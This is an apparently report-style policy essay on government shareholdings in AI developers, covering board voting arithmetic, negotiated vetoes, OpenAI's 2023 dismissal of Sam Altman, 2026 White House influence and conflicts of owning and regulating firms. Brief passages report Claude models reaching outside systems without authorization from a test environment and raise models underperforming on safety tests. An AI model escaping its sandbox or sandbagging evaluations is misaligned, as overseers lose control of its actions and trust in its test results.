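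In a board election, the state's nine candidates would tie with the other side's nine, and none would be elected. Under Delaware's default rules, directors stay in office until shareholders elect their successors, so the founders' directors would continue to run the company. Either side could ask a court to appoint a custodian to resolve the deadlock, but the court would not simply seat the state's candidates.

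In practice, this deadlock could break easily because some small shareholders never vote. If the holders of 90 million ordinary shares didn't vote and everyone else opposed the state, the state would win by 1,900 million votes to 1,810 million. Under plurality voting, it could then fill every seat up for election. Low turnout would not help it approve a merger, though, because it would still have only half of all outstanding votes.

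The founders could also give the state a majority by selling shares. If they sold 10 million of their ten-vote shares, and those became ordinary shares in the buyers' hands, the votes not held by the state would fall by 90 million and the state would have 51.2 percent of the total. The state would also gain a majority if the company bought back shares from other investors. The bill requires the company to issue matching shares to the government when it issues new stock, but it does not require the government to return any when other holders' votes fall.

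Sanders's plan would therefore likely give the state control, rather than just a deadlock, at a company with many small shareholders, but not necessarily at one with a few committed owners. If Congress wanted to guarantee control, it would have to take slightly more than half the votes. If it wanted the state to block decisions without running the company, it should limit how the commission votes in board elections, since the result may otherwise depend on shareholder turnout.

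### When most shareholders cannot elect most directors

The company could also have one special share, with no economic value, that lets a trust elect five of the nine directors. If the state then buys 79.9 percent of the company in ordinary shares, it has 67.7 percent of the general votes and can fill the other four seats. The trust's five directors can still outvote the state's four if they vote together, so the board can keep a chief executive whom the state wants to remove. Under Delaware law, the state also could not use its general votes to remove the trust's directors without cause, because only the class that elected them can do that.

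A government that bought ordinary stock in Anthropic would be in a similar position. Even if it owned every Class A share, it would have 49.9 percent of the general votes and the founders would have 50.1 percent. If the founders did not vote together, the government could elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, but those directors would be a minority. At OpenAI, the government could not count on electing any directors.

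Because the bill requires the government to receive half of every class of stock, Anthropic would have to issue it a second Class T share and a second Class F share. The two Class F shares would presumably divide their 50.1 percent of the general votes equally. The government would then have exactly 50 percent of those votes, with 25.05 percent from Class F and 24.95 percent from half of the Class A stock. It would also hold one of the two Class T shares, so it could block the trust's choice of directors but could not elect its own. Both elections could end in a tie, and low turnout would not break a tie over the trust's seats, because the trust would certainly cast its single vote.

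The same would happen at OpenAI if the foundation's power comes from a special class of stock, as it appears to. But the bill takes only stock or partnership interests, not rights held under a contract. A company that saw the tax coming could give its founders a contractual veto over major decisions, and the government's shares would carry no part of that veto. Companies that had to separate their AI business would have a particularly good opportunity to do this, because they would be writing a new charter and new contracts just before the tax applied.

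### The rights a state would have to negotiate

A state that wants a seat on an AI developer's board has to get it from whoever has the power to fill it. The simplest way is to get a promise to choose the government's nominee. OpenAI's foundation could agree to appoint one such director, or Zuckerberg could agree to vote for one. The owners of General Motors made similar promises in their stockholders agreement. Anthropic's trustees might find this harder, because they are supposed to choose directors using their independent judgment. They could more easily agree to consider the government's candidates than to accept them.

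The state could instead ask for a new class of stock that elects a director, like the share it received in U.S. Steel. This right would be more durable because it would be in the charter and wouldn't depend on the founders keeping a promise. Changing a Delaware charter normally requires approval from the board and a majority of the votes. If the change would weaken the powers of an existing class, that class usually gets a separate vote. Some charters already allow the board to create preferred stock with special rights, which can make the shareholder vote unnecessary.

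If a trust elects five of a company's nine directors, adding a tenth seat for the state would end the trust's majority. The trustees would probably object, and the charter might forbid it. The company could preserve the majority by giving the state one of the founders' four seats, or by adding two seats, one for the state and one for the trust, which would then elect six of eleven directors.

To control the board, the state would have to persuade the foundation or trust to give up its power to appoint most directors, or persuade the founders to convert their supervoting shares into ordinary ones. If the founders in the example converted theirs, each share would carry one vote, so 5 percent of the stock would bring 5 percent of the votes. A state that already owned 51 percent would then control the board. But a company that had volunteered a 5 percent gift would be unlikely to agree to such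 a change.

A veto is a more realistic request. Since 2024 Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without that shareholder's consent, as long as the promise does not conflict with the charter. Such a contract works no matter who elects the board. The state would have to list the decisions it wanted to veto before signing.

The government would also have to protect its rights in a stock market listing. Private investors' rights to appoint directors and receive information often end when a company goes public, as OpenAI is planning to do. Anthropic set up its founders' 50.1 percent when it listed. If the government accepted OpenAI shares with ordinary contract rights, a new charter at the listing could leave it with the shares but almost none of those rights. The agreement would need to say that the government's rights continue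 after the listing, and that OpenAI cannot create a new class of stock that overrides them without the government's consent.

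## Using votes and board seats to change what an AI developer does

An AI developer's managers decide whether to train or release a model. Shareholders don't vote on it, and directors sometimes find out afterward. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. A government representative on that board would probably have known no more than she did.

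### Who makes seven important decisions

The details differ between companies, but power is usually divided as follows.

| Decision | Who decides today | Right that reaches it best |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Chief executive and research leaders, within the board's budget | Veto above a stated amount of computing |
| Releasing a model | Chief executive, after an internal safety review | Veto tied to test results |
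| Securing model weights | Managers and security staff | Contract with a security standard and inspections |
| Funding safety work | Chief executive, within the board's budget | Contract that sets a minimum |
| Replacing the chief executive | Board | Majority of the board seats |
| Selling the company | Board, then shareholders | Veto, or enough votes to defeat the sale |
| Giving the government access | Chief executive, unless a law requires it | Contract |

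Directors usually consider a training run as part of a budget. They might approve $20 billion of computing contracts one year before researchers decide which model to train. A veto over training runs therefore needs a threshold that the government and the company can both measure, such as a number of calculations. The threshold in the Sanders bill, 10²⁵, would be too low for this purpose because many ordinary runs now exceed it. The total would also have to include later rounds of training, or a company could stay under the limit by improving an old model in stages.

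Managers generally decide on releases, but OpenAI is a partial exception. A safety committee of its foundation's board can halt a release under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general. But employees may use a model for months before selected customers do, and the public gets it last. A veto over only the public release would therefore leave the company free to use a dangerous model internally.

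A veto does little to protect model weights, because the danger usually comes from something the company hasn't done. A contract can set a security standard, limit how many employees can copy the weights, and let government inspectors test the defenses by trying to steal the weights.

Managers can cut safety work without making a formal decision that anyone could veto. In testimony reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell described the end of two of the company's safety teams, one that worked on keeping AI under human control and one that studied the risks of artificial general intelligence. A contract could require a minimum amount of money and computing power for safety work, though managers might meet that minimum by relabeling ordinary product work as safety research.

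Replacing the chief executive is the only decision on the list that a board majority can make and carry out on its own. A state veto over a successor's appointment could block an unacceptable candidate but wouldn't remove the current chief executive.

Shareholders' votes matter most when a company is being sold, although a state with 10 percent of the votes could block a sale only if the vote was close. A developer can transfer much of what makes it valuable without being sold. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and paid to license its models, but did not buy the company. A veto that covered only mergers would not have applied to this deal.

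The government can get access to models without owning shares. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. A large stake would be a poor substitute for such an agreement, because a shareholder's right to inspect records doesn't include a right to test models.

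### Two state directors, then five

Suppose the state appoints two of a developer's nine directors, and the charter follows Delaware's defaults. Those two receive the same board papers as the other directors and can inspect company records for purposes related to their work as directors. They can ask the head of security to explain a break-in, and they can propose that outsiders test a new model.

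The state's two directors can't order anything, and they can block a decision only when the other seven are closely divided. If those seven split four to three in favor of a release, the state's votes defeat it by five to four, but if they split five to two, the release goes ahead by five to four. The state's directors can't prevent a meeting by staying away, because the other seven are enough for a quorum. They can cause a small delay, because section 141 of the Delaware Code lets a board act without a meeting only if every director consents, so one refusal forces the others to meet.

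The state's directors can only influence questions that reach the board. A chief executive can avoid an argument with them by treating a release as a management matter, as OpenAI evidently treated the release of ChatGPT. The board can also give sensitive work to a committee without a state director. A government with two directors would therefore gain more from a seat on the safety committee and a rule that certain decisions must go to the full board than from a third director.

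With five of the nine seats, the state's directors can pass any motion that needs only the board, as long as all five attend and agree. They can dismiss the chief executive, cancel a training run, set a safety budget and require managers to bring them every major release. If one is absent and the other eight split evenly, the motion fails. The five can also stop the board from acting by staying away, because the remaining four aren't a quorum. They can't sell the company without shareholder approval. At the leading developers, the state could get five seats only if the founders, foundation or trust gave up control.

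Even a board majority relies on the company's managers to carry out its orders. Staff can halt a training run and directors can confirm it the same day, but an order to make a model safe is much harder to carry out or verify.

### What a state director may do and pass on

A state director's fiduciary duty leaves room to vote for safety. A director who thinks a model could help criminals attack hospitals can oppose its release because the company might face lawsuits, lose customers or provoke new regulation. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But a director can't properly vote to delay a model because an agency wants to help a rival catch up, or because the president is angry with the chief executive.

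Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the board learns that a model helped its testers design a dangerous virus. The state's directors can urge managers to report this to the government, and can ask the board to vote on reporting it. They generally can't send the board papers to the Commerce Department themselves, because directors must keep company information confidential unless the law requires disclosure or the company agrees to it. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware court reasoned that an investor may generally see what its board nominee sees if everyone understands that the nominee represents the investor. Relying on this rule would be risky for a government, because courts developed it for private investors, not for an owner that also regulates the company.

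The state's directors might also miss the discussions that matter most to the government. If a developer is considering a lawsuit against an agency, the other directors can form a committee that excludes the state's directors and withhold the company's legal advice from them.

A board observer may be better than a director at informing a government agency. Observers normally owe no fiduciary duty to the company, so a contract can let them report on named subjects, such as test results or thefts, to a named office. The company can still ask an observer to leave while the board hears legal advice. A state that wants both information and influence could ask for an observer and a director and keep the two jobs separate.

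### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job within five days. The episode is the best test so far of how much power formal control over an AI developer gives those who hold it.

At the time, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company. It had six members: Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on who served on the board. Four directors could dismiss the chief executive, and no shareholder could overrule them.

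Much of the detail comes from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk owns a competing developer, and his lawyers chose many of the questions. Sutskever's account is still fairly credible because parts of it embarrass both sides, including Sutskever himself.

Sutskever had thought about his concerns for around a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He testified in October 2025 that he had kept the memo from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to end the discussions (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

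The evidence was weaker than the directors needed. Most or perhaps all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. One claim concerned whether a model called GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review. Sutskever had thought at the time that he knew whether it had, and whether Altman had opposed the review, but he conceded that he had never known either. He also testified that the board had rushed because its members were inexperienced.

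Murati later supported the main complaint, testifying that Altman had told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board. The directors may well have been right about him, but when they acted they had little evidence that would persuade anyone else.

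McCauley testified that after the dismissal, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing it as an "evil coup." OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

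Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining directors also met Anthropic about a proposal to merge the two companies, according to Republic World's *OpenAI showdown*. But the board soon agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner and McCauley resigned. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial* reported that a lawyer for Musk pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. If this is accurate, Microsoft had more say over the new board than some of the directors who had just voted.

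The old board still had its legal powers. The directors could have refused to resign, but they would then have controlled a company without most of its staff. Whether that would have been better depends on how dangerous they thought OpenAI was. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve its mission, but he was sure this was not such a case.

The directors had also depended on Altman for information. McCauley testified that they "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a board can't accept incomplete or unreliable information from a chief executive and may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. His account of the board's authority is sound, but dismissal is a drastic way to solve an information problem. With their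 own auditor, or regular private meetings with the safety staff, the directors could have checked the claim about GPT-4 Turbo before acting on it.

The failed dismissal may also have weakened the people who worried most about safety. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, and the two safety teams she described closed the following year. The new board may not have caused the closures, since OpenAI was also becoming more commercial.

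### Would a government have done better?

A government would have some advantages over OpenAI's old board in dismissing a chief executive. It could spend months preparing, choose a successor in advance, publish its reasons and promise money to keep the company running. It could also discourage a rival from hiring the whole staff, since every large technology company needs something from Washington. When the Obama administration pushed out General Motors' chief executive, the company accepted it because it needed government loans to survive, whereas OpenAI's directors had nothing comparable to offer or withhold.

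But GM's workers could not take the factories with them, while AI researchers know much of what a competitor needs, and several companies would hire them immediately. Many also have large sums at stake. Republic World reported that Sutskever's holding in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He testified that in 2023 he had not worried about losing his equity, but employees with less money might worry if a government's decision threatened the share price. Some would probably also refuse to work for a company whose leader the president had chosen.

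The OpenAI case is less informative about smaller decisions. Employees who would resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might accept a two-month delay to a release, especially if the company's own safety staff supported it. A state that used its rights to impose such a delay would probably meet less resistance than OpenAI's board did. A narrow veto may therefore be more useful than one would expect from the number of votes the state holds, although a majority of board seats is less useful than it looks for dismissing a popular leader.

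### Computers, copies and technical facts

AI developers depend on some resources that other companies own. OpenAI, for example, got much of its computing power through deals with Microsoft. If five state directors ordered OpenAI to stop a training run, Microsoft could rent the computers to another company or use them to train its own model. Owning shares in OpenAI would not give the state the right to enter Microsoft's data centers or read its logs. The state could require OpenAI to hand over its computing bills, but these would show only roughly how much computing power OpenAI had used, not what it had used it for.

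Copies of model weights can also be outside the developer's control. Cloud companies that sell access to a developer's models often run them in their own data centers, under contracts that a new board can't cancel at will. If a developer has published the weights, as Meta has done with many of its models, anyone may have a copy. A government that then bought a controlling stake in the developer would gain influence over its future models but couldn't recall the copies already released.

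Directors also have trouble judging what the staff tell them. Suppose managers report that a new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The state's directors would need to know who tested it, how hard they tried, and whether the model might have performed below its ability. A retired executive or a Commerce Department lawyer is unlikely to spot a weak test. The state should ask for the right to have its own experts work with the model directly.

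### What Washington obtained without shares

In 2026 the federal government influenced model releases, access to models, safety controls and the choice of a chief executive at companies in which it owned no stake.

In late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval. OpenAI had reason to take the warning seriously, because export controls had kept Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for most of that month. These were the first export controls that the United States had applied to an AI model.

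Two state directors could not have forced either result, and five might have had to fight the managers to do so. A 5 percent stake could even have made the government more hesitant. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion, so a delay that reduced the company's value by 2 percent would have cost the government about $850 million on paper. A negotiated veto could still improve on a warning from a cabinet secretary, because its terms could specify in advance which models need approval, on what grounds, and how long the government has to answer. The government could write the same terms into a contract without buying shares.

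Washington also secured early access to models. After an executive order in June, the White House met the main developers in August to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) described the framework as unpublished, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much access the companies have granted. Owning shares wouldn't remove the secrecy, since shareholder agreements can also be confidential.

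The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29 leaves more for a stake to add. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of safety controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
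- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord also asks companies to make sure their models don't hack other systems. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into outside systems without authorization after reaching the internet from a test environment.

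In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that they promised only to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by that date. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

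A government stake could turn these promises into covenants that a court can enforce, and could give the government a seat on the committee that receives the auditors' reports. Under the accord, the auditors report to the companies' boards, so a company could learn of a serious problem and the government might not. This is the clearest case in which a well-negotiated stake would give Washington something it doesn't already have. However, Congress could achieve the same result for every developer by making the audits compulsory and requiring that the government receive copies of the reports.

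Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, is an example of government influence without ownership. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 after reports about his personal conduct raised a national security concern. The following week, the board's chair said on an earnings call that the directors did not intend to bring him back. President Trump then publicly asked for Huang's return. Raw Story's *White House brags about Trump's meddling* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, reported that Trump joined a call with the board hours before it voted. On November 23, Nvidia announced that the directors had unanimously reinstated Huang.

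"I convinced them," Trump told CNBC, as quoted in *'Totally involved'* (Gioino, 2026). He probably deserves some credit. Nvidia attributed the directors' confidence on national security to senior officials, and no ordinary shareholder could have given them that assurance. But the directors also had a strong commercial reason to change their minds. The company had suffered badly since Huang left, and its shares rose 34 percent on the day he returned. If something else had satisfied the directors about the security risk, they might have reinstated him without the call.

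The next day Trump told the New York Post that he had thought about asking for a government stake in Nvidia. On December 1, CBS News covered a report that he had raised the idea of a federal investment. He had not yet discussed it with the company, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*, and nobody had disclosed the size of the stake or how it would be funded. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, thinks Trump already has leverage over Huang, though of a different kind from the unpaid grants he used at Intel. A small stake would add almost nothing to the government's influence over who runs Nvidia, since the president had just helped change the board's mind without any votes.

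This kind of influence has serious weaknesses as a safety tool. It depends on what the president wants, and at Nvidia, Trump wanted the board to set aside a security concern. He also personally owned between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, although the White House says outside advisers control his trades. Public pressure doesn't always work either, and Intel's chief executive kept his job after Trump demanded his resignation. A future president may not care about model safety, but a right in a charter or a long contract would remain available to later presidents.

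### Rights that would make a stake matter for safety

A stake would do the most for safety if it came with a few rights over decisions that managers now make alone. The state would need a way to detect breaches of those rights and a remedy suited to each. Because a court can't recall published model weights the way it can undo a merger, the agreement should let the state seek a court order before a release and charge a large fixed penalty if the company releases them in breach of the agreement. Employees will see many breaches first, so the company should have to let them report to the state's observer and promise not to punish them for it.

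The thresholds, tests and deadlines would need regular updating, because a threshold that covers only the most dangerous models this year may cover most models two years later.

| Right | What the company would agree to | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| Training veto | Get consent before a model's total training passes an agreed number of calculations | Computing bills and usage records that don't match the company's declarations |
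| Release veto | Get consent before anyone outside the test team, including employees, uses a model that failed an agreed test | Immediately, if the release is public; in access logs, if the use is internal |
| Control of weights | Get consent before sending weights to another company or country, and accept inspections | Transfer logs and inspectors' findings, though a theft may leave no trace |
| Minimum for safety work | Spend an agreed amount of money and computing power each quarter | An auditor's check of what the projects listed as safety work really did |
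| Sale veto | Get consent for mergers, for licenses to the weights, and for deals that move most of the research staff | Company filings, or many researchers leaving for the same buyer |
| Notice of dismissals | Give the state written reasons before dismissing the chief executive or the head of safety | A departure that the state learns about from the news |
| Incident reports | Tell a named agency within three days if someone steals weights or a model breaks into an outside system | A later report from a victim, an employee or the auditor |
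| Direct information | Let the state's observer read the auditor's full reports and question safety staff in private | A refused request, or a report that differs from the auditor's own copy |

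## Choosing who votes the shares and when to sell

Somebody has to vote the government's shares, use its vetoes and decide when to sell. The choice of who does this matters more at an AI developer than at a steel company, because the government may also have to decide whether the developer can release its products.

### Four possible holders

| Holder | Example | Who can give orders | Who can remove the decision-maker |
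|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Commerce, at Intel | The president | The president, at any time |
| President | U.S. Steel | Nobody | Voters, or Congress by impeachment |
| Trustees | AIG | Nobody, within the terms of the trust | Whoever the trust agreement names |
| Commission | Sanders bill | Nobody, within the terms of the law | The president, for neglect or misconduct |

The president can tell a cabinet secretary how to vote the shares and dismiss one who refuses. But it is clear who is responsible, and Congress can call the secretary to explain a vote. Commerce would be an awkward choice to vote shares in an AI developer. It enforces export controls and runs the center that evaluates new models, so one secretary would be both the company's regulator and its shareholder. The Treasury would have less of a conflict.

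A president who holds the rights personally can act within hours, and no other official can overrule the decision. Federal conflict-of-interest law generally bars cabinet secretaries from deciding matters that affect their own investments, but it exempts the president.

AIG's trustees could vote as they liked, but they relied on the New York Fed for information and needed its approval to sell. Trustees for an AI developer would need their own technical staff and a budget that officials can't cut. The trust agreement would also need to give them a clear purpose. If it required them only to protect the taxpayers' investment, they might have to vote against a costly delay to a dangerous model.

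A commission has firmer legal protection because a new president can't rewrite its powers alone, but the president may be able to fire its members. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the president could fire the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency at will, although Congress had required a good reason. Older cases gave commissions with several members more protection, but the court has moved steadily toward presidential control. Congress should therefore not count on a rule like the one in the Sanders bill.

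### Britain's arm's-length company

Britain tried having a company, rather than ministers, manage the government's shares in rescued banks. During 2008 and 2009 the government spent £45.5 billion rescuing Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), now called NatWest, and its stake peaked at 84.4 percent, according to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*. The government also rescued Lloyds, and UK Financial Investments (UKFI) managed both stakes. As UKFI's only shareholder, the Treasury could replace its board.

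UKFI's executive chairman, James Leigh-Pemberton, told the Treasury Committee in *Oral evidence* (2014) that the company operated at arm's length, in the sense that it ran its own day-to-day operations. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) had already concluded that the government had interfered in both banks, particularly RBS, sometimes directly and sometimes "using UKFI as its proxy," The Independent reported. The commission warned that people would increasingly see UKFI as a "fig leaf" for direct government control.

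The commission thought that moving UKFI further from ministers was "extremely unlikely" to end the interference, according to Mortgage Solutions (2013), and recommended closing UKFI and making the Treasury directly responsible. George Osborne, the finance minister, disagreed. Leigh-Pemberton later told a committee of the UK Parliament that he did not recognize the fig-leaf description. Both men had an interest in defending the arrangement, but the commission's remedy would have made interference easier as well as more visible.

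The government kept UKFI until March 2018, when its staff and work moved to UK Government Investments (UKGI), another company owned by the Treasury. Most of UKGI's directors are independent. At NatWest's annual meeting in April 2025, UKGI voted for 26 of the 27 resolutions (UKGI, 2025). It did not vote on the other one, which let the bank buy back shares from the Treasury. Not voting was a sensible way to handle a conflict of interest, but UKGI's votes with the board on everything else are weak evidence of whether it would have resisted a minister.

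An American version could keep the separate company and address the commission's objection by requiring cabinet secretaries to put every instruction in writing and publish it within a few days. Secretaries could still apply pressure by telephone, but the company could resist by asking for the order in writing.

### Owning and regulating the same company

Axios pointed out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest in decisions about limiting the company's models. The Sanders bill would give voters the same interest through the fund's annual payments. If safety rules permanently reduced the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10 percent, the annual payment would eventually fall by about $100 a person.

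The conflict of interest can also make regulation harsher. A government that owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic could profit from restrictions that drove Anthropic's customers to OpenAI. When Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026, it owned shares in neither company. If it had owned part of OpenAI, it would have struggled to show that its stake did not influence the decision.

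American AI developers offer no direct evidence yet, because the government does not own any of the leading ones. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), compared how public and private operators complied with American clean air and drinking water laws. Public operators broke the rules more often and were less likely to pay a penalty. This is worrying, but the study covers bodies that governments own outright, many of them local utilities with no shareholders.

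After the 2008 rescues, political interference mostly concerned business decisions. Kahan and Rock describe how Representative Barney Frank called General Motors' chief executive about a Massachusetts parts warehouse the company planned to close. The warehouse stayed open. They also describe constant pressure on government-supported banks to lend more to small businesses. This pressure comes closer to a regulatory conflict, since a bank regulator would normally want a weak bank to lend cautiously.

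Kole and Mulherin (1997), in *The Government as a Shareholder*, found less harm. They studied American companies that the federal government temporarily held after seizing them from German and Japanese owners during World War II. The companies replaced many directors but kept their senior managers, and performed about as well as private competitors. The study did not examine whether regulators treated the companies leniently, and the government had seized them because of the war, not to direct an industry.

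Supporters of public ownership reply that it also gives the government information and the public a say. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), of the progressive think tank the Roosevelt Institute, ask in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* whether the public will have any meaningful influence over how a handful of AI companies change work and public debate. Their examples of countries with public stakes include Germany, with its holding in Volkswagen.

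Volkswagen is also a warning that board seats don't always give a government the information it needs. The state of Lower Saxony has about a fifth of the votes and two seats on the company's supervisory board, but American regulators exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests in 2015. The state's stake may not have weakened enforcement, since many European carmakers without a state owner also escaped close scrutiny.

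A government can reduce the conflict between owning shares in a firm and regulating it by keeping its shareholding office apart from its regulator, with no shared staff and no private discussion of pending decisions. However, officials who report to the same president will still know what the president wants. If the government held the same percentage of every developer, it would lose that reason to favor one over another, but it would still have a reason to regulate them all leniently.

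### One owner in rival developers

Equal stakes also give the state less reason than a company's private owners to want competition. Suppose the state owns half of each of two developers, and one cuts its prices to take $10 billion of sales from the other. The first company's private owners gain, but the state gets almost nothing, because it also owns half of the company that lost the sales.

*An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that under the Sanders bill, government directors with a common agenda would vote similarly at every company. Ordinary index funds own shares in many rivals, so the paper goes too far in calling common ownership generally illegal. But the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, restricts purchases of shares that substantially reduce competition, and Section 8 of the act bars one person from serving as a director of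 two competing companies.

The commission could appoint different people to each board, but antitrust agencies have applied section 8 to investors who did that. It is doubtful whether the law would bind the commission. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service because it is part of the government, and a fund inside the Treasury could probably make the same argument.

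That makes the bill's own ban on using votes to coordinate competition more important. The Forum doubts that anyone could enforce it, because the law would give all the directors the same goals. Nobody would need to arrange a common policy if seven commissioners had already set one. That doubt is reasonable, but a court could act on obvious evidence, such as an instruction to two companies to raise their prices together.

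A common owner could be an advantage for safety. A developer that delays a dangerous model alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, while an owner with half of both companies loses little from the delay. Congress could keep companies from challenging such delays under the ban on coordination by exempting votes that apply a published safety test. It could also require the test by law, which would cover developers in which the state owns no shares.

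A government stake in just one developer could give that company an advantage over its competitors. David Sherman, a strategist at the cloud company io.net, told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would give one AI company "a government stamp of approval." Customers that depend on federal contracts might prefer OpenAI's models even if a competitor's were better.

### What other shareholders can do

Suppose the state owns 60 percent of a developer and persuades it to sell the Pentagon access to its models for $100 million less than that access is worth. The other shareholders bear $40 million of the loss. The state bears the other $60 million as a shareholder but saves $100 million as a customer.

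If a private owner did this, the other shareholders could challenge the deal in a Delaware court as unfair. With the government as the owner, they first have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government without its consent. Kahan and Rock examined three laws in which Congress has given that consent:

- The Federal Tort Claims Act covers wrongful acts, but it is unclear whether a breach of a shareholder's duty counts. The act also excludes decisions that Congress left to officials' discretion.
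- The Tucker Act covers claims based on the Constitution, federal laws and contracts with the government. It creates no rights of its own, so shareholders need another law or a contract that the government broke.
- The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court stop unlawful agency action but does not provide damages.

Kahan and Rock concluded that a suit under the first law would probably fail even if the breach were clear, and that claims under the other two would need courts to extend existing law.

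Shareholders can also sue the company's directors, who are not immune merely because the government elected them. The directors might argue that agreeing to the discount was in the company's interest because refusing would have angered an owner that also regulates it. Kahan and Rock considered it unsettled whether Delaware courts would accept this argument. Even if the directors owed no damages, a court might block the contract as unfair. But Kahan and Rock advised Delaware's judges to avoid such cases if possible, because a fight with the federal government might threaten the state's role in company law.

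Delaware made such a suit harder in 2025 by giving more protection to deals that independent directors or disinterested shareholders approve. It also clarified that a holder with less than a third of the votes normally doesn't count as controlling, so a 10 percent government stake would rarely trigger the duties of a controlling shareholder. The Sanders bill would go further at AI companies. According to the American Action Forum, it would protect the fund's directors, and any other directors who agreed with them, from liability for putting public goals first.

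Immunity also matters when the government sells. If Commerce sold a developer's shares a week before banning exports of its best model, the buyers would lose money because of a decision the government already knew about. Verret's *Treasury Inc.* argues that existing theories of corporate law fail when a controlling shareholder is immune from both corporate and securities law. Buyers might have no claim against the government itself, so the sale rules have to prevent such sales.

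### When the Constitution binds the company

The First Amendment stops the government from censoring speech but does not stop a private company from refusing to publish it. An AI developer can therefore close an account because it dislikes the user's politics. If the developer counted as part of the government, the user could sue.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had rejected a billboard display by the artist Michael Lebron because it was political. The law that created Amtrak said that it was not a government agency. The court held that Congress could not settle the constitutional question with a label, because the government could then escape its duties by setting up companies. A company is part of the government for these purposes if:

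1. the government created it by a special law;
2. it exists to further governmental objectives;
3. the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit applied this test to a mortgage company that the government had taken over in 2008. Caroline Herron, a contractor, claimed that Fannie Mae had ended her work because she criticized a program it ran for the Treasury. Congress had created Fannie Mae for public purposes, so the first two conditions were met. But Herron's constitutional claim failed because the court held that the government's control was "indefinite but temporary," and compared it to federal ownership of a private company's stock. The First Circuit later agreed, according to The WBK Firm's *1st Circuit Holds Fannie and Freddie Are Not Government Actors*.

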